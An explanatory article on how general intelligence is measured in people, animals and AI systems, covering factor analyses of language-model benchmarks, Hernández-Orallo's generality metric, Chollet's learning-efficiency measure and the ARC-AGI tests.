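Brain studies might help show whether g reflects a common mechanism, though they are hard to interpret. Ng and colleagues estimated g from ten cognitive tests taken by 1,192 people, and found that measures of how brain regions connect predicted g better than they predicted fluid or crystallised ability. A common mechanism could explain this. However, their main analysis based g on a set of tests and each of the other two abilities on a single test. A score based on more testing usually contains less noise, which makes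 it easier to predict, whatever its cause.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers apply the method to AI by putting programs in the rows of the table and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the columns. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with people mathematical rather than cognitive, meaning that the same calculation applies whatever goes on inside the programs.

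In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the performance of 29 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling" (predicting the next piece of a text), and concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic". The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples.

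Ilić and Gignac took a much larger sample of models from a public leaderboard in March 2024. Their twelve tests included school mathematics, commonsense reasoning, and exam questions in law, medicine and history. They expected a general factor with four broad abilities below it, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but that structure did not fit. After some adjustment, they settled on a strong general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training.

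Later studies found much the same positive correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used thousands of models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, although only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

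| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Factors or components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 82% of the variance between them |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor with 66%, and a smaller one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | One dominant component with 90% |

The correlations are stronger than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, but much of the difference comes from how models and people are tested. Ilić and Gignac point out that models' scores contain less noise because a benchmark can have thousands of questions, while tests for people have to be shorter because people get tired. Across their six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, down from 0.73 for the full set. All their tests were also verbal or mathematical, and people's scores on verbal tests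 alone correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60, so the remaining gap is fairly small.

The number of factors differs between studies partly because the researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) kept three because that number gave stable and interpretable results, and labelled them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. It also used varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to spread any general factor across them, so this analysis was unlikely to find a general factor. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Correlated factors are compatible with a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

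The research organisation Epoch AI uses this regularity to build a measuring scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a single capability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, *b*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models can then have a place on the same scale even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark, provided that other models connect the benchmarks they did take. This is useful for following progress over time, but the formula allows only one dimension of capability from the start. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding can get the same index as one with the opposite profile. The fact that Epoch can calculate an index is therefore not separate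 evidence for a general factor. The evidence is in how closely the actual scores match the predicted ones.

### Size, training data and the choice of models

Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, which could produce a general factor even if the abilities had nothing deeper in common. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with model size, usually measured as the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Kearns argues that the dominant factors in their study and in that of Burnell and colleagues were stand-ins for size. He checked this in his own data by predicting each model's score on each task from its size, subtracting the prediction and correlating what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

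This is a substantial drop, but 0.48 is still about as high as the average correlation in people. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale, because a small model trained for longer on better text can beat a larger one. Krakauer instead removed the trend over time, which should capture most kinds of steady progress. The first component fell from 90% of the variance to 77%. A large general factor remains after either correction.

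It is unclear whether researchers should control for model size. If extra parameters make a model better at everything, then size is a common cause of the correlations, which is the sort of thing Spearman was looking for in people. But this would not show that a model uses the same internal processes for law and arithmetic, because a larger model might just have room for more separate skills.

Model size may not affect all skills equally. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, it correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at about 0.50 with reasoning and language modelling. Instruction tuning (further training in following requests) correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). These are correlations among 29 models, not experimental results, but they are hard to explain if a single capacity underlies every score.

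Another objection is that language models learn from much the same text. Identical text cannot explain why one model outperforms another, but differences in the amount or quality of text might. Internet text covers many subjects, so a developer who collects more of it, or filters it better, may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Developers also work to improve their scores on popular benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of training text and any of their factors, although the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate one. Ilić and Gignac had training data information for too few models to check. The objection remains open, and a good test would be to train many models on deliberately different mixtures of text.

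Public leaderboards add another problem because they list many slightly altered versions of the same few models. If most of the rows are versions of one good model and one bad one, the correlations mainly reflect the gap between two systems. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates with increasingly strict filters, leaving 2,415, then 1,599 and finally 591. The results hardly changed. This filtering deals with outright copies, but the strictest filter compared the models' names and parameter counts, so two descendants of the same model could both remain if their names were different enough.

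The correlations also depend on which tests are chosen. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although most of his other pairs correlated strongly. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a spatial memory task in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only images and 0.99 when also given the same information as text. For people, the format made no significant difference. Text-only tests would not have revealed this gap, though models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may have closed it.

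Krakauer also examined the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads them as trade-offs in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. However, the negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's above-average scores must then balance its below-average ones, and with five tests this forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs of benchmarks that stay positively correlated may still be informative. In Krakauer's data, advanced mathematics stayed correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

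### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also thought that g mattered less among abler people. When he divided the people he had tested into two groups, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. He compared this to diminishing returns in economics, where adding more of one input helps less and less. On this view, low general ability holds a person back at everything, but once a person has enough of it, special skills matter more. The bottleneck in process overlap theory implies a similar pattern.

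Later researchers replicated the finding many times, but critics have explained it in other ways. Able people may find ordinary tests so easy that they don't need to think hard. When Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave abler people harder problems in a 1995 experiment, the abler group showed higher correlations instead. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who otherwise defended the importance of g, noted that the abler groups usually varied less, which by itself lowers correlations. For example, height and weight correlate clearly among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults between 180 and 182 cm tall.

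*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) looks for this law in AI systems, using results from a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 video games that were new to them. Each game had five levels, which made 245 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, so a program that won one game was barely more likely to win another, even though the organisers had designed the competition to reward general players.

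He then ranked the programs by their average performance and calculated the correlations within overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest. The correlations did not fall as ability rose. The game levels were useless as a measure of difficulty, so he estimated difficulty from how often the programs failed and matched stronger groups with harder tasks. With this matching, the correlations rose slightly with ability, but the trend was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes.

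A second experiment tested 400 randomly generated programs in tiny artificial worlds, each a ring of cells that hold a 0 or a 1 and change according to a fixed rule. Each of the 256 possible rules counted as a task. Programs earned reward for being surrounded by 1s. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, but Hernández-Orallo suspected that programs that wrote many 1s were doing well everywhere. When he reversed the reward in half the trials and gave the programs access to their rewards, the correlation dropped to 0.004. Nearly all of the apparent general factor had come from behaviour that suited the scoring rule. Something similar could happen with language models if many benchmarks reward the same behaviour, such as giving answers in the expected format.

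Neither experiment showed Spearman's law, and Hernández-Orallo did not claim to have established the reverse, which he named the "universal law of augmenting returns". The programs were too weak and too specialised to settle the question, because their general factor was already so small that it could not shrink much further.

Krakauer's results for language models look more like Spearman's. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among the stronger models of the following six months, it explained 77%. He attributes the fall to developers' growing specialisation, for example in coding. But each figure comes from only seven models. When he shuffled the scores to remove any real relationship, the first component for seven models still explained up to about 58% of the variance. Both figures are well above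 that, so the general factor is probably real in both periods, but a difference of 15 points between such small groups is weak evidence of a decline. He reports a further fall, to 64% on four of the benchmarks, for models released after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models.

Jensen's objection applies here as well. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. The general factor may have become weaker because models specialised, or only because the tests had become so easy for them that their scores differed less. Harder benchmarks and more models from each period would help separate these explanations.

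## Measuring the generality of a single individual

A g factor summarises how the members of a group differ, so it cannot show how general any one of them is. In *I.G.* (2018), Hernández-Orallo describes copies of a perfect program that fail at random, one on 10% of all questions, another on 20%, and so on. The copies that do well on one test do well on all the others, so the g factor is as strong as it can be. Yet the copy that fails half the time fails on trivial questions as often as on hard ones, and few people would call it general. Individual g scores have a similar limitation, since a person with very even results and a person with very uneven results can get the same score.

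*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality for a single person, animal or program. An agent counts as fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty.

### The agent characteristic curve

Calculating an individual's generality requires a difficulty, *h*, for every problem on a test. The *agent characteristic curve*, written ψ(*h*), shows the share of problems an agent solves at each difficulty. Most people's curves start near 1, because they solve nearly all the easy problems, and fall towards 0 as the problems get harder. A specialist's curve may be low or jagged from the start, because the specialist also fails easy problems outside its specialty.

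*Capability*, Ψ (capital psi), is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5. Capability differs from the average score because each difficulty level counts equally, however many problems the test has at that level. Adding a hundred easy questions to a test raises most people's averages but hardly changes their measured capability.

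Generality depends on where the area lies. To capture this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the curve's first moment, *M*, in which success counts for more at higher difficulties:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

Among all curves with the same area, the one with the smallest moment stays at 1 until *h* = Ψ and then drops straight to 0. The moment of this step is Ψ²/2. The *spread*, *S*, measures how far a curve departs from the step, and generality is its reciprocal:

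$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

For a perfect step, 2*M* equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose four agents take a test with difficulties from 0 to 10, and all have a capability of 5. One solves 80% of the problems below difficulty 5 and 20% of those above it. The area under its curve is 4 in the lower half, where the average difficulty is 2.5, and 1 in the upper half, where the average is 7.5. So *M* = 4 × 2.5 + 1 × 7.5 = 17.5, and *S* = √(35 − 25), or about 3.2. The last column of the table gives a normalised score, which the next paragraphs explain.

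| Agent | *M* | Spread *S* | Generality 1/*S* | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Solves 80% below 5, 20% above | 17.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | +0.77 |
| Solves half at every level | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves nothing below 5, everything above | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The agent at the bottom solves the hardest problems but has the lowest generality. An agent that solves only the hard half of a test has probably found a trick that works on those problems and not on simpler ones.

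Spread is in units of difficulty, so a spread of 3 means one thing on a scale from 0 to 10 and another on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparisons between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use two landmarks. If the scale ends at *q*, an agent that does equally well at every difficulty has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ), and an agent that solves only the hardest problems has twice that. They call these *S*²cnst (for a constant curve) and *S*²max, and define normalised generality, γ (gamma), as

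$$\gamma = -s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 - S^2_{\text{cnst}}}{S^2_{\text{max}} - S^2_{\text{cnst}}}}.$$

They state that γ runs from −1 to +1, but the formula as printed takes the square root of a negative number for any agent that does better on easy problems. For the 80% and 20% agent, the fraction is (10 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −0.6. The sensible reading is to take the root of 0.6 and then restore the minus sign, which gives *s* = −0.77 and γ = +0.77. The formula then covers the whole stated range.

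High generality makes an agent predictable. If a perfectly general agent solves one problem, it solves every easier one, and the more capable of two such agents solves everything the other can. When generality is less than perfect, the spread measures how gradually the agent's success declines as problems get harder. If the decline follows a cumulative bell curve, the spread equals that curve's standard deviation. An agent with a capability of 10 and a spread of 2 would then solve about 84% of problems at difficulty 8 and 16% at difficulty 12.

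*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) instead defines generality by how much an agent's results vary among problems of the same difficulty. An agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect up to 2 both have infinite generality on this definition and on the 2021 one, so capability has to be reported alongside generality. On the 2018 definition, the agent that solves only the hard half would also have infinite generality, because its results never vary within a difficulty level. The 2021 measure avoids this by accounting for where on the difficulty scale the successes lie.

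If everyone in a group is general in this sense, a positive manifold follows. Hernández-Orallo calculates that if all the members are perfectly general, and their capabilities and the questions' difficulties follow the same bell curve, single questions correlate with each other at about 0.47 on average. If the questions are sorted at random into tests, the tests correlate at above 0.99. But a positive manifold does not imply that the members are general, since the randomly failing copies produce a strong one without being general.

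### Results for people, animals and programs

Five of the experiments used difficulty scales based on the problems themselves. The table shows the four that tested people or animals.

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
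| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the maze test, a player traces a route through a lattice to collect as many yellow dots as possible. Each person attempted 23 mazes, whose difficulty depended on features such as size, dot density and number of steps. About 13% of the players had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as grabbing the closest dots or staying near the middle. Luck probably explains some of the negative scores too, since one slip on an easy maze matters a lot when there are only 23.

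The maze results also show that an individual measure can identify very general players even when factor analysis finds no dominant general factor. Here, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in people's answers.

In a letter series puzzle, people continue a sequence such as a, c, e, g or fill in a missing letter. The researchers measured difficulty by Levin's Kt complexity, which is the smallest total, among all programs that solve the puzzle, of the program's length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Although Kt is defined without reference to people, their success fell as Kt rose. Their mean generality was 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36).

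Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions among the letters had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series of other kinds. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality. These are the results one would hope for from a measure of specialisation. The result for a program that answers "a" to every question is less reassuring. Its generality was not as low as that of the programs that always give some other letter, but only because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy questions.

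In the object recognition test, subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown, for example a zebra or a dromedary. Difficulty was measured from the distortions. The results were averages for eight groups: the 1,472 people, the five macaques and each of six types of neural network. People had both the highest capability and the highest generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against reading much into the correlation of 0.92, because the range of difficulties was small and the design of the experiment could have produced it. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, but none of the networks did so consistently.

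Averaging over subjects does not seem to explain the human lead, because combining subjects with different limits makes the curve less steep and so lowers generality. For example, two perfectly general people with capabilities of 3 and 7 would produce a joint curve with a spread of 2.

The rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already met, with up to 72 odours in a session. Difficulty was the number of odours to remember. Researchers often score this task by counting correct answers until the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. But most of the rats had nearly flat curves, and their performance declined slightly, starting well before any such limit and continuing well after it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore doubt that the rats have a fixed working-memory capacity on this task. Their interpretation is plausible,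 though ten rats are too few to support any conclusion from the correlation of 0.16.

None of the four correlations is negative, which the researchers count as evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns, as restated in terms of their own measures. They also conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The evidence for that is mixed, because in another test in the same paper, simple programs that learn from reward were about as capable as people and more general.

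### How much depends on the difficulty scale

The curve depends on the agent's observed results and on how someone has rated the difficulty of the problems. Hernández-Orallo (2021) calls task difficulty "the elephant in the room" in the subtitle of a talk, *The Generality of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*.

A new difficulty rating can stretch the scale or reorder the problems. If it stretches the upper half of the scale in the worked example, so that difficulties from 5 to 10 now run from 5 to 15, the agent that solves everything up to 5 still has a capability of 5, but the agent that solves only the hard half now has a capability of 10. The second agent is now rated twice as capable as the first, although neither has solved anything new. Hernández-Orallo accepts that capability changes in this way, for instance when the scale becomes logarithmic, and argues that some scales are more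 meaningful than others, especially those that measure something that adds up, such as effort.

Stretching changes normalised generality less. The step still scores +1, the flat curve 0 and the hard-half agent −1, and the score of the agent with 80% and 20% falls only from 0.77 to 0.75. Reordering the problems has a much larger effect. If the hard half becomes the easy half, the agents at the top and bottom of the table swap places.

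The choice of difficulty scale can affect results in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that identify iris species from the length and width of petals and sepals. They rated each flower's difficulty in two reasonable ways. One was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to other species, and the other was the number of conditions a decision tree checks before classifying it. The correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. The most general program was a kind of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, another type of classifier, on the other.

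When a problem has no obvious difficulty of its own, the researchers derive difficulty from scores, which makes high generality easier to find. One of their methods turns each task into a series of targets, such as beating the lowest-ranked competitor, then the next, and so on. Anyone who reaches a high target has also reached the lower ones, so success can hardly increase with difficulty. The researchers used this method to calculate the mean generality of 0.74 for 53 orangutans on physical puzzles, so that figure is not comparable with the 0.31 for people on mazes.

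The problem is worse when people and machines take the same test, because what is hard for one may be easy for the other, as with chess and walking. On a scale based on human results, a computer that can do every task that is easy for computers may look like the agent that solves only the hard half. Its negative score would then reflect a poor choice of scale rather than a narrow range of abilities. The same doubt applies to the neural networks' failures on slightly distorted pictures, since the distortions that are hardest for a network may not be the ones the scale treats as severe.

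Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend basing difficulty on the problem itself or on the resources needed to solve it. They think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but do not claim to have one. A scale based on either also keeps one agent's score independent of the other agents. In factor analysis, by contrast, adding many copies of one odd program can make the ordinary programs look like the odd ones.

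A resource-based scale such as Kt still depends on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. Hernández-Orallo argues that the dependence is weaker, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to a problem's difficulty, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula the same constant appears in an exponent. This is an improvement, but the constant could still be large enough to reorder every problem on a short scale. He accepts that different reference machines might give very different scores for capability and generality, and suggests practical ways to reduce the bias, such as testing everyone with unfamiliar equipment or with problems made of new and abstract elements.

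The letter series provides the best evidence that a scale can apply to more than one kind of subject, because a purely computational definition of difficulty predicted what people would find hard. But letter series are only one kind of puzzle, and nobody has shown that the same approach can compare the difficulty of a social problem with that of a maze.

### General within a test

A high score means that an agent is general on a particular test. Someone who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty gets the same maze score whether or not they can cook or hold a conversation. In his 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo similarly says that AI systems that do well on intelligence tests can be general within the test while being highly specialised for that kind of test.

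Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the generality of the 12 programs in the 2005 world computer chess championship, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of playing against it. The programs could do nothing but play chess, yet their mean normalised generality was 0.73. This means only that they usually beat weaker programs and lost to stronger ones. Zappa, the winner, was among the least general because it drew with Fute, which finished last, and won every other match.

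The curve can also fail to show a missing ability. If all the easy questions in a test are about vocabulary and all the hard ones are about mathematics, a person who knows every word and no mathematics would have a perfect step and infinite generality. The measure detects a domain where the agent is weak only if the test has questions from that domain at difficulties where the agent otherwise succeeds. Hernández-Orallo proposes controlling for variety as well as difficulty, by choosing a level of difficulty first and then sampling evenly from the different solutions at that level. This would fix the vocabulary test in principle, but the test designer would need a list of the possible solutions and a way to compare difficulty across domains.

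Low generality is ambiguous too. An agent that solves half the problems at every level may fail in half the domains, or it may be unreliable in all of them. The 2018 report addresses this by using expected results instead of single attempts. For example, an agent might count as able to do a task if it would succeed at least 70% of the time. Estimating this requires many attempts at each task, which is easy to arrange for a program but difficult for a person, who will remember earlier attempts.

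### Later work on language models

The 2021 paper describes the language models of the time as "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks". By the paper's measure, this suggests fairly high generality and low capability. Language models have since become much more capable, but this alone does not show whether they have become more general. The whole curve may have moved to the right, or the models may have begun to solve some hard problems while still failing some easy ones. Either change could raise an average benchmark score.

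A language model's results also depend on how the user words the request, so the same model could have different curves with different users. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge lists two follow-up papers on the user's role, *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* and *Your Prompt is My Command*, which involve some of the same researchers.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses the curve and its spread to argue that generality is the only indispensable part of evaluating AI models. It claims that an average score changes arbitrarily with the choice of tasks, while scores that account for difficulty remain stable when the mix of tasks changes. This is true when more easy questions are added, which raises the average but doesn't change the curve. The claim is too strong if the new questions are of a different kind. For example, replacing arithmetic problems with equally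 difficult questions about pictures could change a model's success rate at every level of difficulty, and so change both its capability and its generality.

The most direct response to the problem of difficulty is to build better scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes general scales for explaining how AI systems perform and predicting how they will do on new tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Martínez-Plumed co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper.

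## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks

An agent characteristic curve shows what an agent can do when tested, but not how much practice it needed to get there. One student may have needed a week and another ten years to reach the same curve. Chollet thinks this difference matters more than the curve. In his view, generality is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and the skills are only the output of that process.

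### Buying skill

Chollet warns that a developer can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. To show how data alone can do this, he describes a program that stores situations and their correct responses in a table. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and uses its response. It can handle small differences, but how large a difference it can tolerate depends on its rule for judging similarity, not on the size of the table. Even so, a video game can keep producing examples, so the table will eventually hold a close match for almost anything that happens in the game, and the program will play very well.

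Chollet thought the most celebrated game-playing systems of the time worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its opening to the public. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new one on the first try.

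He has no objection to buying skill when skill is all that anyone wants, as with a chess engine.

### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasks with nothing uncertain in them | A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many examples | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
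| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly some other animals |

He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks that people meet. "Universality" would go further and cover every task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, but he does not think AI researchers should aim for it. People don't have it either. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

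### A formula for learning efficiency

In simplified form, Chollet's measure of a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in a chosen scope, of

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

The full version also averages over the courses of training the system might go through and gives no credit for those that end below the required skill.

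The *scope* is the set of tasks being considered, and the *value* is how much the evaluator cares about each one. *Skill* is the system's score on a task. The remaining quantities measure information, and all are defined in terms of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

*Priors* are the share of that program's information that the system already has before training on the task. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. *Experience* is the relevant information that training supplies, added up step by step. If a learner fails to take something in and needs it again, that information counts again. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program's information still missing after combining what the system started with and the shortest program that fits the training examples.

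Suppose a learner has to label numbers "yes" or "no" and sees two examples, −0.75 (no) and 0.15 (yes). The shortest rule that fits them is "yes if the number is positive". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the closer one would have been right.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each learn a card game until they win half their games against the same opponent. Ann and Ben both start with a fifth of the information they need. Ann learns something the first time she sees it in a practice game, while Ben has to see it repeatedly. Cleo has already played a very similar game.

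| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Ann scores twice as high as Ben, although both would get the same result on a test of skill. Cleo needs the least practice but gets the lowest score, because her prior knowledge both increases the denominator and leaves her less to work out.

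Nobody can compute priors, experience or generalisation difficulty, because all three depend on the length of a shortest program, which cannot be computed. The same problem rules out computing Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Evaluators can measure skill, and they choose the scope and values. Chollet advises comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, and then seeing which one reaches a fixed level of skill with the least experience.

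Oddly, the formula also gives no credit when the shortest rule that fits the training examples keeps working on all later cases, because the generalisation difficulty is then zero. A scientist who found a short law that fitted every past and later observation would get no credit, however hard the law was to find.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One puzzle's rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another's is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three tries to build the second, with the right size and every cell correct.

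The puzzles control for priors by relying only on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, meaning innate assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words and no pictures of real things. To control for experience, Chollet made every puzzle different and kept 200 of the 1,000 private. His evidence that people could solve them was limited at first. He gave them to three people with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

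ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but harder rules, which often have several steps or involve symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on these tests, tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1.

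The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years but still did badly. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test. Some entrants to the 2024 competition trained their models further on each puzzle's examples, and the best score reached 53.5%, or 55.5% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, also made progress where earlier language models had not. The 2025 competition winner scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both tests, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

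### Games without instructions

Chollet had already listed the format's weaknesses in 2019. Answers were marked only right or wrong, and the test-taker could not experiment. He suggested measuring how much feedback a learner needed before it could do a task reliably. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, takes a similar approach. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced it as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

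Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to find out by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

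The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, it gets (*h*/*a*)² of the credit, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

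About 500 members of the public tested the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might fail some. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was at first the second-best of ten players. In the paper's April 2026 version, it is roughly the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to match.

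| System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, at launch | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The two September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both were records, set on 55 games that the foundation keeps back for testing commercial models.

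### Model or harness

A *harness* is the software around a model. In these tests, it passes each picture of the game to the model, sends the model's move back to the game, and determines which earlier information to include in the model's input at the next turn.

At launch, the foundation refused to use harnesses for official scores, beyond a short fixed instruction and the model's own last reply. An early trial shows why. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game but stayed at 0% in another. The researchers had built harnesses around a few public games, so the model's skill came from strategies they had supplied, which Chollet would call priors. Those strategies helped only in games they happened to fit.

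OpenAI objected that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and older material is condensed into summaries. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is about a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

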